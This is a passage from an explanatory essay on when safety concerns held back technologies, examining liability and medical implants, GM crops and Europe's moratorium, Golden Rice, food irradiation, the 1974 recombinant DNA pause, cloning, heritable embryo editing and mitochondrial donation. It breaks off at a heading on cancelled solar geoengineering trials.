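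Congress exempted most suppliers from these lawsuits in 1998, and implant patenting recovered four or five years later. It did not rise above its earlier trend, which suggests that the missing inventions were lost rather than postponed. Galasso and Luo estimate that the loss of these devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting any benefit from fewer faulty implants. The study is good evidence that liability can remove products nobody complained about, but it measures inventions that never reached patients. Existing implants mostly stayed on sale while their makers stockpiled materials.

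### When liability discourages innovation and when it encourages it

In 1990 the business scholar Michael Porter blamed American product liability for holding back innovation and called for an overhaul. These cases seem to support him, but people remember them because something went badly wrong. Results from studies of many companies are more mixed.

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared large American manufacturers' spending on liability insurance and research in the early 1980s. At low and moderate liability costs, companies with higher costs did more research, but at very high costs the effect was negative. For a company with average liability costs, the effect was a 15 percent increase in research as a share of sales, for example from 2 percent to 2.3 percent. The link was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing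 processes, as one would expect if companies were trying to design safer products.

Comparing companies at one time can't fully separate cause from effect, because a company that launches many new products may attract more claims and pay more for insurance. Changes in the law give better evidence. In an earlier study, from 2017, Galasso and Luo found that medical device patenting fell in states that made it harder to sue doctors. Doctors who fear lawsuits apparently want devices that make mistakes less likely, which gives inventors a reason to supply them.

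*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, a later paper by Galasso and Luo, looked directly at lawsuits over medical devices. The companies that were sued introduced fewer new products in the category that drew the lawsuits, but not in other categories, and they did not patent less. The lawsuits also appeared to lead them to develop safer devices afterward.

Liability seems to encourage better products when the company that pays can also make the product safer. A device maker can redesign a device that injures people, and it saves money with each injury it prevents. DuPont could not redesign Vitek's jaw joint, and Merrell could not make Bendectin safer if it was already harmless, so the only sure way for either to avoid new claims was to stop selling. The size of the business also matters, since DuPont risked millions of dollars for a few thousand dollars in sales.

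Galasso and Luo think suppliers are most likely to leave when harm is hard to predict and many of their customers are small firms that would go bankrupt if sued. They expect the same conditions in artificial intelligence and robotics. Exempting suppliers from liability removes their reason to leave, but an injured person may then have nobody to sue except a bankrupt company. The vaccine program avoids that problem by paying injured families from a tax on every dose, while the 1994 aircraft law provides no such compensation for most people hurt in older planes.

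## Measuring how far restraint reached: modified crops and irradiated food

After Bendectin left the American market, Canadians went on buying the same drug. Genetically modified (GM) crops and irradiated food have spread even more unevenly. Nearly all of Brazil's soybeans are GM, but most European countries grow no GM crops. American companies irradiate a large share of their spices but hardly any of their chicken. Any claim that safety concerns stopped either technology therefore needs to specify the place, product and years.

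### What to record

The simplest method is to check, for each product, country and year, whether the law allowed the product and whether people used it. If it was legal and nobody used it, the cause may be distrust, price or lack of need. Laws on growing and importing often differ. De Grazia, Rada and Graff, in *Diffusion of Genetically Modified Crop Technology*, found that 74 percent of the approvals governments gave GM crops between 1992 and 2024 were for import as food or feed, and 26 percent were for planting.

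A country may lack a GM crop for reasons other than safety. Farmers in Burkina Faso quickly took up GM cotton from 2008, but gins got less fiber from it than from conventional cotton, so the country's cotton companies went back to conventional seed.

### Where farmers plant GM crops

Breeders make GM crops by inserting genes, often from bacteria. Most GM crops on the market survive a weedkiller, produce a protein that kills certain insects, or both. AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data* reports that farmers planted a record 216 million hectares of them in 2025. The United States had about 75 million hectares and Brazil 70 million. China's GM area grew by 79 percent in a year, and Ghana planted its first GM crop, a cowpea. Argentina ranked third in 2024 with 23.8 million hectares, according to Seed World's *Adoption Record* (2025).

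Inf'OGM, a French site critical of GM crops, calculates that in 2024 the United States, Brazil, Argentina and Canada had 85 percent of the world's GM crop area, and that soybeans, maize, cotton and canola made up more than 99 percent of it. Its data covered 28 countries growing GM crops, while ISAAA (2026), which promotes the technology, counted 31 for the same year. Inf'OGM also says GM crops cover only 4.2 percent of the world's farmland, but that figure includes pasture, and they cover about 13 percent of cropland.

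Where governments allow GM crops, farmers usually switch to them. De Grazia and colleagues found that in Argentina GM varieties went from 10 to 90 percent of the soybean area in three years, while American farmers took 15 years to make the same change with maize. They cite a review of 147 studies in which GM crops raised farm profits by 69 percent on average. Governments may have approved the crops where farmers stood to gain most, so farmers elsewhere might have been slower to adopt them. But lack of interest among farmers can't explain why whole continents grow so few GM crops.

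### Europe's undeclared moratorium

The European Union (EU) approved several GM crops in the mid-1990s but none between October 1998 and May 2004. National governments voted on each application, and enough of them refused approval to halt new authorisations, though no law declared the halt. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products.

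Distrust of regulators contributed a lot to European resistance to GM food. In March 1996 the British government admitted that beef from cattle with mad cow disease had probably killed people, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. The first large shipments of American GM soybeans arrived that autumn, mixed with ordinary ones. In 1998 the scientist Arpad Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats, and in 1999 a laboratory study found that pollen from insect-resistant GM maize could kill monarch caterpillars. The Royal Society judged Pusztai's experiments flawed, and later field studies found that the maize posed a negligible risk to monarchs, but by then European supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own brands.

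The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003 about the EU's halt on approving GM crops. American officials put the loss in maize exports at about $300 million a year. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had unlawfully delayed approvals through a general de facto moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003. It also ruled against six governments that had banned crops the EU had already approved, because the bans were not based on proper risk assessments. The panel did not rule on whether GM products were safe. The dispute probably did little to end the halt, since the EU adopted its labelling rules in 2003 and approved a GM sweet corn for import in 2004, before the panel ruled.

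During the moratorium, farmers elsewhere kept planting GM crops, and the world's GM area grew from 27.8 million hectares in 1998 to 81.0 million in 2004, according to *Pocket K No. 16* (2020).

The ban on new approvals lasted less than six years, but most of Europe has gone without GM farming for almost thirty. New approvals after 2004 were mostly for imports. The EU buys tens of millions of tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year, mostly GM, to feed animals. Spain and Portugal are the only members that grow GM crops, and they grow only one type of maize, approved in 1998. Since 2015, national governments have been able to ban a crop on grounds other than safety, such as farm policy or land use, and 17 have done so. The German company BASF won approval for a GM potato in 2010, after more than 13 years, and gave up on selling it in Europe two years later, citing lack of acceptance.

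A rough calculation gives an upper limit on how much planting Europe's restraint prevented. EU farmers grow about 22 million hectares of maize, rapeseed, soybeans and cotton. If 90 percent of that were GM, as in the leading countries, the area would be

22 million × 0.9 ≈ 20 million hectares

or about 9 percent of the world's GM area in 2025. The true figure is probably lower, because the insect that the approved maize resists does little damage in northern Europe.

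### Sterile seeds and wheat

In March 1998 the US Department of Agriculture and the seed company Delta and Pine Land received a patent on a way to make a crop's seeds sterile. The company would treat its seeds with an antibiotic before selling them, to activate a series of inserted genes. The plants would grow normally, but late in the season they would make a toxin that killed the embryos in their seeds. Farmers could sell the harvest but not replant it. Critics called the technology "Terminator". Monsanto, the largest seller of GM traits, was trying to buy Delta and Pine Land, and in October 1999 it promised not to sell sterile seeds. In 2000 the countries in the UN biodiversity convention recommended against field tests.

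Sterile seed fails two of the tests for restraint over a safety concern, although it is often cited as a technology that public opposition stopped. Nobody ever showed that it worked in a field, and the main objection concerned income and dependence, because poor farmers rely on saved seed. Critics warned that pollen could sterilize some of a neighbor's seeds, but sterility would also have limited the spread of GM genes. Monsanto gave up little, because it could already use contracts to forbid farmers to replant its seed.

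Monsanto's weedkiller-tolerant wheat worked in field trials, which the company ran in many American states from 1998. Monsanto dropped the wheat in May 2004. Buyers in Europe and Japan had said they would refuse it, and many growers feared losing exports of ordinary wheat, since the two are hard to keep apart. Monsanto also pointed out that farmers were planting about 25 percent less spring wheat than in 1997. Fear of GM food abroad was probably the main reason for the decision, although the shrinking market makes this less certain. No country grew GM wheat commercially until Argentina began planting a drought-tolerant type around 2020.

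This restraint on a single crop may have mattered more than Europe's restraint on many crops. Farmers plant roughly 220 million hectares of wheat and 165 million of rice, more than the area of all GM crops combined, and almost none of it is GM. Some of this difference would exist anyway, because companies have fewer proven traits to offer in these crops, but the refusal of foreign buyers also gave companies less reason to develop any.

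### Golden Rice

Golden Rice contains added genes that make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds and kills young children in countries where people eat mostly rice. Its inventors, Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer, described Golden Rice in 2000, but safety concerns explain only part of the long delay that followed. The first version had too little beta-carotene, and a later one yielded less than ordinary rice, so breeders had to switch to another version. Opponents also uprooted a trial in the Philippines in August 2013, and Mongabay's *Is the genetically modified, nutrient rich Golden Rice as safe as promised* (2023) quotes one of their leaders as willing to do it again.

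The Philippines was the first country to allow commercial planting. PhilRice, the government institute that developed the local variety, received its permit in July 2021, and farmers in selected provinces had begun planting by late 2022, according to ISAAA's *Philippines Continues Biotech Lead in Southeast Asia* (2022). Regulators in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had also cleared the crop after reviewing its safety.

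On April 17, 2024, the Philippine Court of Appeals revoked the permit for an eggplant that makes its own insecticide and stopped work on it. The petitioners included Greenpeace and MASIPAG, a network of farmers and scientists. According to the Inquirer, the court cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects, which is close to the precautionary principle. The ruling remained in force in December 2025 while the Supreme Court reviewed it, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025).

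The ruling did not stop GM crops in general. Filipino farmers planted 741,000 hectares of GM maize in 2025. In April 2026 the government approved commercial planting of a different GM rice, with extra iron and zinc, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026). Neighboring countries made different choices about the same products:

| Product | Philippines | India | Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|---|
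| Insect-resistant eggplant | Court stopped it in 2024 | Government stopped it in 2010 | Farmers have grown it since 2014 |
| Golden Rice | Court stopped it in 2024 | Never approved | Never approved |
| Insect-resistant cotton | Approved in 2023 | Farmers have grown it since 2002 | Approved in 2023 |

The eggplant is the clearest case of restraint in the table. It worked in Bangladesh, where the climate and the pest are much the same as in eastern India, so farmers there would probably have planted it too. Golden Rice is less certain. It grows well enough, but nobody has shown that it reduces vitamin A deficiency in a whole population, and the court stopped the planting that could have settled the question. Its opponents also told the Philippine government that the beta-carotene breaks down quickly in storage.

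### The EU's new law on gene editing

Gene editing can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen place without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited plants fell under the rules for GM crops. The EU replaced that position with a new regulation on June 17, 2026. According to the European Commission, which proposed it, the regulation came into force on July 16, 2026, but will apply only from July 17, 2028. Until then, the GM crop rules still cover these plants.

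Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* explains that the law divides the plants into two categories. Plants with a limited number of changes that could have come from conventional breeding will count as conventional once authorities verify this. Plants with more complex changes will still need a risk assessment and an authorization. Parliament insisted on excluding plants made to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides from the first category, however small the change. Insecticidal plants might raise a safety question of their own, but the objection to weedkiller tolerance is mainly about a style of farming.

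Japanese shoppers have been able to buy a gene-edited tomato since 2021, so Europe will be at least seven years behind. The delay will reach the ten years that count here as serious only if companies take several more years to bring plants to market.

### Food irradiation

An irradiation plant passes food by a source of gamma rays, X-rays or electron beams. The radiation damages the DNA of bacteria, insects and sprouting tissue, which kills them or stops them from multiplying. The food doesn't become radioactive. Companies use irradiation to rid grain, fruit and spices of pests, delay ripening, and reduce the bacteria in meat. Regulators measure the dose in kilograys (1,000 joules of energy per kilogram of food). A dose of 10 kilograys kills most bacteria but would warm water by only about 2.4 °C, so the food stays raw.

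In the United States, the FDA allowed irradiated wheat, potatoes and canned bacon in 1963. It withdrew its approval for bacon in 1968, after a review found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. It approved no new uses until the 1980s. In 1981 the World Health Organization reviewed the research and concluded that food irradiated at doses up to 10 kilograys was safe. The FDA examined more than 400 animal studies and found only five that were good enough to support safety on their own.

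In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner class food irradiation as a regulatory false positive and report that every national and international committee since the early 1980s has found the food safe to eat. Critics replied that researchers couldn't test for a wide safety margin because animals refused to eat heavily irradiated food. They also pointed to chemicals that form only when fatty food is irradiated. One of these damaged DNA in laboratory tests, though the researchers had not checked its purity. These objections are reasons for further research, but they are weak evidence of harm when so many reviews agree that the food is safe.

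More than 60 countries allow irradiation of at least one food. The EU allows it only for dried herbs, spices and vegetable seasonings, although a few member states permit more. The United States allows it for spices, fruit, vegetables, poultry, red meat and eggs. A survey found that about 405,000 tonnes of food were irradiated worldwide in 2005, less than 0.01% of the food produced. China has expanded its use since then, but irradiated food is still a tiny share of production.

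### Law, labels and distrust

The FDA has allowed irradiated chicken since 1990, so American law can't be the main obstacle to it. Shops must label whole irradiated foods with a symbol and the words "treated with radiation" or "treated by irradiation", but irradiated spices in processed foods need no label. Companies irradiate roughly a third of the spices sold in the United States but only a tiny fraction of the meat.

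GM food in Europe follows the same pattern. Shops must label a food if more than 0.9 percent of an ingredient is GM, and few supermarkets stock food with that label. Meat and milk from animals fed GM crops need no label, and Europeans consume a lot of it. In both cases the technology spread where shoppers could not see it, which suggests that companies avoid it elsewhere mainly because they expect shoppers to refuse it.

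Labels may not cause the distrust, though. They seem to matter most when people already fear the labelled ingredient. British supermarkets sold about 1.8 million cans of clearly labelled GM tomato purée from 1996, at a lower price than ordinary purée, and dropped it in 1999 after the scares. American food companies have had to disclose GM ingredients since 2022, with no obvious loss of sales.

Irradiation also competes with other ways of controlling bacteria in meat, such as cooking it or washing carcasses with hot water or acid. Spices are harder to clean with heat, which drives off their flavor, so the difference in labelling only partly explains why irradiation is more common for spices than for meat. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that irradiating a tenth of the country's poultry would save up to $50 million a year, a small sum for so large an industry. Without the distrust,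 irradiated meat would be more common, but it might still be a minor product.

### Objections that are not about safety

The safety evidence on GM crops is about as strong as the evidence on irradiation. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences compared disease rates in North America, where people had eaten GM food for twenty years, with those in western Europe, where they mostly had not. It found no sign that the food had harmed anyone's health, but it found that heavy use of a single weedkiller had created a serious problem with resistant weeds. The committee advised regulators to judge each new plant by its own traits, so its findings do not establish that every future crop will be safe.

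Many objections to GM crops would apply even if the crops were harmless. Patents let seed companies forbid farmers from saving seed, and four companies now sell more than half of the world's commercial seed. Organic farmers can lose their higher prices if GM pollen reaches their fields. The same arguments came up over Europe's new law, although it loosens the rules only for plants that could have come from ordinary breeding. EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) carried a complaint that Parliament had failed farmers, consumers and breeders. The law's final text allows patents on edited plants, except for traits found in nature, and adds safeguards for farmers who save seed, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026).

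The complaint about patents is weakest for Golden Rice, because its inventors donated the technology to poor farmers, as PhilRice's *Malusog Rice* explains. The campaign against it continued anyway, and PAN Asia Pacific's *Court Victory Vs. Golden Rice And Bt Eggplant In The Philippines ‘inspiring’* still called such crops "profit-driven". Campaigners' stated reasons are a poor guide to their motives here, because someone who cares mostly about corporate power has to argue about safety to win in a court that hears claims about health and the environment.

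Counting only objections about safety changes some cases much more than others. Sterile seed drops out entirely. Europe's bans since 2015 become weaker examples, because governments could impose them without claiming any danger. Most of Europe's moratorium of 1998 to 2004 still counts, because it followed food scares and ended after the EU tightened its rules on safety and labelling. So do the halts on modified eggplant in India and the Philippines, and much of the restraint on wheat and Golden Rice. People avoided irradiated food even though it involves no seed patents or dependent farmers, but some of them objected more to the nuclear industry than to the food.

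## Telling a pause from lasting restraint: recombinant DNA, human embryos and solar geoengineering

Governments, courts and shoppers held back genetically modified crops and irradiated food, but in a few other fields scientists were among the first to ask for restraint. In 1974 molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments, and researchers have since made similar requests about editing the genes of human embryos. Many climate scientists long avoided even studying ways to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. The 1974 pause lasted only about seven months, although people cite these cases as proof that scientists can stop a dangerous technology.

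### Pauses, norms and laws

A pause, or moratorium, can run until a set date or until someone meets a condition such as finishing safety tests. A norm is a shared expectation that nobody will do something, and it works because people who break it lose funding, jobs or respect. A law is enforced by courts and usually stays in force until a legislature changes it. A pause that nobody ends can become a norm, and a scandal can turn a norm into a law, so each stage of a case needs its own dates.

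Separating safety objections from moral ones is harder because many people hold both. It helps to ask what evidence would satisfy an objector. Good trials can resolve a worry about birth defects, but not the belief that parents should never choose a child's genes. As with modified crops, people probably overstate the role of safety when they give their reasons, so what they do after the risk falls is better evidence of their motives.

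### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA joined from different sources. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut out a piece of DNA, splice it into a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy) and grow the result in the bacterium *E. coli*. But *E. coli* also lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease.

In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in the letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumors, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The eleven signers included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped invent the technique. They admitted they were worried about "potential rather than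 demonstrated risk". For work with other animal DNA, they asked only for careful thought, so their request was narrower than the moratorium on recombinant DNA research that Russo describes in *Reconsidering Asilomar*.

The signers also asked for an international meeting, which was held at the Asilomar conference center in California from February 24 to 27, 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues report in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that 155 people came, including 21 from the news media. In a show of hands, an overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could go ahead with suitable containment. This meant safer laboratories (physical containment) and bacteria and plasmids that would not survive outside the laboratory (biological containment), which participants spent some of their free time designing.

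In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, issued rules for work with recombinant DNA that set four levels of laboratory security and prohibited a few kinds of experiment. The rules bound only federally funded researchers, though companies generally followed them. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard, went further and stopped the riskier work for about seven months.

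The NIH began to loosen the rules in 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no advance approval. By then researchers had tested some of the dangers directly. In one experiment, government scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumor virus into *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice, and the mice did not become infected. The laboratory strain also survived poorly in the human gut.

The strict rules were inconvenient while they lasted. In 1978 a Harvard team flew to a British military laboratory to try to clone the human insulin gene, because it had no laboratory secure enough at home. Genentech avoided the problem by building its insulin gene from chemicals, since the rules did not cover synthetic genes. The FDA approved Genentech's insulin in October 1982, only eight years after the letter.

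Safety was almost certainly the main reason for the pause in recombinant DNA research. The scientists who called for the pause knew that several groups were planning the experiments, and most work resumed once there were safer ways to do it. The Asilomar conference had a session on ethical and legal questions, but its votes were about containing hazards. The pause held back research rather than deployment, because the technique had no practical application in 1975. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) acknowledged this. Together, the pause and the strict rules caused a delay of well under ten years.

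Some of the requested restrictions lasted much longer. Decades later, the NIH still required special approval to give a dangerous microbe resistance to a drug that doctors use against it, or to clone the genes for the deadliest toxins. These narrow restrictions seem justified, although the broad fear of recombinant DNA seems to have been a false alarm.

### Four ways of making a baby

Restraint on human reproduction has led to very different results for different techniques:

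| Technique | United Kingdom | United States | Births |
|---|---|---|---|
| In vitro fertilization (IVF) | Legal with a license | Legal | More than 10 million worldwide |
| Mitochondrial donation | Legal with a license since 2015 | Blocked by a budget rider | Eight in the UK by July 2025, and a few elsewhere |
| Heritable gene editing | Illegal | Blocked by a budget rider | Three, in China |
| Reproductive cloning | Illegal | No federal ban, but the FDA says it needs permission | None confirmed |

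In IVF, a doctor fertilizes eggs in a laboratory dish and transfers an embryo to the womb. In 1971 Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, who were developing the method. It wanted safety tests in monkeys first, and it thought limiting births mattered more than treating infertility. The next year an editorial in the journal of the American Medical Association called for a moratorium. The theologian Paul Ramsey argued that doctors had no right to experiment on a child who could not consent, a moral objection that would apply even if the risk were small. Others objected to the loss of embryos.

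Edwards and Steptoe continued with private money, and Louise Brown was born in July 1978. From 1975 the US government required an ethics board to approve any federal funding for IVF research. The board found the research acceptable in principle in 1979, but the government let the board lapse, so the research never received federal funding. American clinics didn't need it, because patients paid. The first American IVF baby arrived in December 1981, and by 2023 IVF accounted for 2.6 percent of US births, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026).

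The birth of healthy babies settled most of the safety dispute, but the Catholic Church still opposes IVF because its objection was never mainly about risk. IVF does not count as a technology held back by safety concerns, because that would require it to have been ready years earlier and refused to patients, and Edwards and Steptoe did not achieve a birth until 1978. Opponents cut off some research money and perhaps delayed the field by a few years.

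### Cloning since Dolly

In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. They had fused a cell from a ewe's udder with an egg whose DNA they had removed, then let the egg develop into an embryo. They made 277 such eggs and got one lamb. Many cloned animals die before birth or soon after, because an adult cell's DNA carries chemical marks that switch genes on and off, and the egg often fails to reset them.

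Cloning remained inefficient in species closer to humans. In 2018 Chinese scientists reported two healthy monkeys cloned from fetal cells, after transferring 79 embryos to 21 females. They also tried cells from adult monkeys, as copying a living person would require, and transferred 181 embryos to 42 females. Two monkeys were born, and both soon died.

Britain banned reproductive cloning in 2001, and dozens of other countries have also banned it. The US House of Representatives passed bans in 2001 and 2003, but they failed in the Senate, largely because they would also have outlawed cloning embryos for medical research. In 2005 the United Nations General Assembly voted 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, for a nonbinding declaration against cloning. A company linked to a religious sect announced the birth of a cloned baby in December 2002 but never produced any evidence.

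Human cloning has been held back for almost thirty years, but it is not a feasible technology by the definition used here, because nobody has shown that it works in people. The danger would be reason enough to stop a doctor today, and in 2002 a panel of the US National Academies recommended a ban on safety grounds, to be reviewed within five years. But safety is probably not the main reason cloning stays banned. Governments would be unlikely to lift their bans even if cloned animals were as healthy as others, because only about one American in ten tells pollsters that human cloning is morally acceptable, and the UN declaration was about human dignity. Demand would be small in any case, since infertile couples can use IVF or donated eggs and sperm.

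### How an embryo edit can go wrong

Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so the resulting child can pass the change on. CRISPR, the usual tool, has a molecule that finds a chosen stretch of DNA and an enzyme that cuts it. The cell repairs the cut, and researchers try to steer the repair toward the sequence they want.

An off-target edit is a change outside the intended site in the genome, which might disable an important gene or raise the risk of cancer. Undark cites a 2020 study that found signs of such edits in nearly nine in ten cells. The repair can also go wrong at the intended site by adding or deleting DNA, and occasionally a whole chromosome disappears.

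Mosaicism means that an embryo's cells do not all have the same DNA. It happens when the editing tool is still at work after the fertilized egg has begun to copy its DNA and divide, so that it changes some cells and misses others. Doctors can check only a few cells without destroying the embryo. Suppose that a harmful edit is in 20 percent of the cells, scattered at random, and a doctor tests five of them. The chance that all five look normal is

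0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

So the test would miss the problem in about a third of such embryos. In practice it is even less reliable, because the doctor takes cells from the outer layer, which becomes the placenta, and the cells that become the fetus may differ from them.

Newer tools avoid cutting both strands of the DNA. Base editing swaps one chemical letter for another, and prime editing can rewrite a short stretch. In a prime-editing study that did not involve embryos, researchers reduced unwanted insertions and deletions to fewer than one in 500 edits. In 2026 Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University reported base editing of human embryos that it never meant to implant. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* says the team found no large deletions or chromosome errors and few small changes. But most edited embryos were mosaics,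 and embryos stopped developing when the team delivered the editor as RNA instead of protein. Egli's team thinks editing between five and 12 hours after fertilization might prevent mosaicism, and it called clinical use premature.

### From the 2015 statements to the startups

In March 2015, before anyone had published an attempt to edit a human embryo, two groups of scientists urged restraint. One group, which included Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had led the 1974 appeal, wrote in *Science* to discourage any attempt to make edited babies. Edward Lanphier, who ran a company that edited the genes of patients already born, and several colleagues asked in *Nature* for a voluntary moratorium on editing human embryos, even for research, because they feared that a public outcry would damage their own field. That December an international summit in Washington said clinical use would be irresponsible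 until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society had reached broad consensus, which a safety trial could not establish.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The father had HIV, but doctors could already prevent infection by washing the sperm, so the girls had no medical need for the edit. His data suggested that the embryos were mosaics and that the edits did not match the natural mutation known to give protection. A court later revealed a third child from an edited embryo, and in December 2019 it sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for illegal medical practice.

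Chinese guidelines had barred implanting edited embryos since 2003, but violating them carried no specific criminal penalty. The births of three children from edited embryos led China to change its criminal code in 2021 to punish anyone who implants an edited or cloned embryo. Nobody has reported health problems in the children, but this is very weak evidence of safety, though some people cite it, because there are only three children and their medical records have not been published.

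American restraint depends on a rider that Congress has put in the annual spending law since December 2015. It bars the FDA from spending money to receive applications for trials with embryos that carry a heritable change, and prevents any such application from taking effect. Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019) describes how House Democrat Sanford Bishop dropped the rider from a draft bill, then accepted its return as a safeguard until other committees could act. The bill for fiscal 2027 includes it, according to FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1*. The rider was never meant to be permanent, but it has lasted eleven years because Congress finds it easier to renew than to debate. It does not apply to privately funded laboratory research like Egli's.

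Calls for a pause have also multiplied. Genetic Literacy Project's *Call for moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019) reports that specialists from seven countries, including Berg, asked in March 2019 for a moratorium on heritable editing. They suggested a fixed period of perhaps five years. In 2021, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted", which treats the restraint as temporary.

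In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT) and two allied groups called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable human genome editing. ISCT (2025) cited the lack of evidence on safety, the small number of patients who would benefit, and the absence of ethical consensus. Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) described heritable editing as both too risky and "ethically fraught". The alliance, which Lanphier had chaired, represents companies that treat patients after birth, which could lose business or public trust if embryo editing went ahead. But independent scientists share the safety argument. The groups repeated their call in November 2025 in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), in response to commercial efforts. Smith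 and Hunt (2026) repeated it in August 2026 in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*.

By 2025 at least three American startups had shown interest in embryo editing: Preventive, Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders. One founder, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics, which promises to work only in the United States and under independent ethical review. By September it was testing its technology on cells (Stein 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*). Preventive has considered working in the United Arab Emirates, according to the Wall Street Journal. At a 2025 meeting in Berkeley, Max Berry of the company Nucleostream said that a well-funded team could implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. The groups that called for the moratorium think the necessary research would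 take much more than a decade.

In US academic laboratories, informal restraint on editing human embryos, even for research, is already weakening. Alexis Komor, who works on gene editing at the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited such work and that Egli's team may have broken it. Researchers in Britain have also used base editing in embryos to study a gene called NANOG, the University of Cambridge announced. According to Newcastle University (2026), British law does not allow clinical use, such as starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

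### Would safe embryo editing be allowed?

Nobody has shown that heritable editing can produce a child with only the intended change, so it has not passed the feasibility test. Safety would be the main reason for its absence if many families would use it, and governments would let them, once it was reliable. Whether they would do so depends on what the editing is for.

Couples at risk of passing on a disease can usually test their IVF embryos and choose a healthy one. Editing has a clear advantage only when every embryo would inherit the disease, for example when both parents have two faulty copies of the same gene. Undark cites a 2019 estimate that such couples have fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States, across 19 single-gene disorders. Up to 200 couples in India may be in this position because of the blood disease beta thalassemia, and possibly thousands in sub-Saharan Africa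 because of sickle cell disease. In a 2020 survey, majorities in all 20 countries favored editing to treat a serious disease present at birth, so safe editing would have a good chance of approval for these families. But it would not be widely used unless doctors also offered it to couples who could have chosen a healthy embryo.

Berry argued that screening leaves so little disease for editing to correct that editing is "only for enhancement", such as making children taller or smarter. Intelligence depends on many genes, so no known edit would raise it much. If one did, much of the opposition would remain after the safety problems were solved. Critics fear that rich families would buy advantages for their descendants, or that parents would feel obliged to do the same as others. *Heritable human genome editing and the politics of law* groups the ethical debate into questions of harm, justice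 and autonomy, and only harm is mainly about safety. Safety concerns therefore explain most of the present restraint on using editing to treat disease, but if enhancement stayed illegal, it would probably be for other reasons.

### Mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, have 37 genes of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in these genes can cause severe disease. Doctors in Newcastle fertilize the mother's egg and a donor's egg, then remove the nuclear DNA from the donor's egg and replace it with the parents' nuclear DNA from the mother's egg. The child gets about 99.9 percent of its DNA from its parents and the rest from the donor. A girl born this way can pass the donor's mitochondria to her children, so the change is heritable.

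British law had barred doctors from implanting such embryos. Between 2011 and 2014 an expert panel reviewed the safety of the technique three times, and in February 2015 the House of Commons voted 382 to 128 to allow it. The regulator issued the first license in 2017. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported eight babies, born to seven of the 22 women who had been through the procedure. All were healthy at birth, though a few had minor medical problems later.

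The main hazard is that some of the mother's mitochondria are carried over with her DNA and multiply. In the Newcastle babies, the share of faulty mitochondrial DNA in the blood ranged from undetectable to 16 percent, while illness often appears only at around 80 percent. But in a Greek trial of a similar technique for infertility, one of six children had 30 to 60 percent of its mitochondrial DNA from its mother. Her mitochondria were healthy, so this did no harm, but it shows that faulty mitochondria could return to high levels.

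Mitochondrial donation is the best evidence that safety concerns explain some of the restraint on heritable changes. The British Parliament also heard religious and moral objections, including the claim that allowing the technique would lead to designer babies, but it lifted the ban once the safety reviews were favorable. The precedent is limited because the technique replaces faulty genes with ordinary ones and can't be used to choose a child's looks or talents.

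In the United States, the budget rider also covers mitochondrial donation, although most public debate has been about editing. An American doctor, John Zhang, went to Mexico to carry out the procedure for a Jordanian couple, whose son was born in 2016. The next year the FDA told him to stop marketing the procedure and said it could not accept an application for a trial. Safety reviews can't end the American ban as they ended the British one, because the rider prevents the FDA from considering the evidence.

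### What the cancelled solar trials would have done

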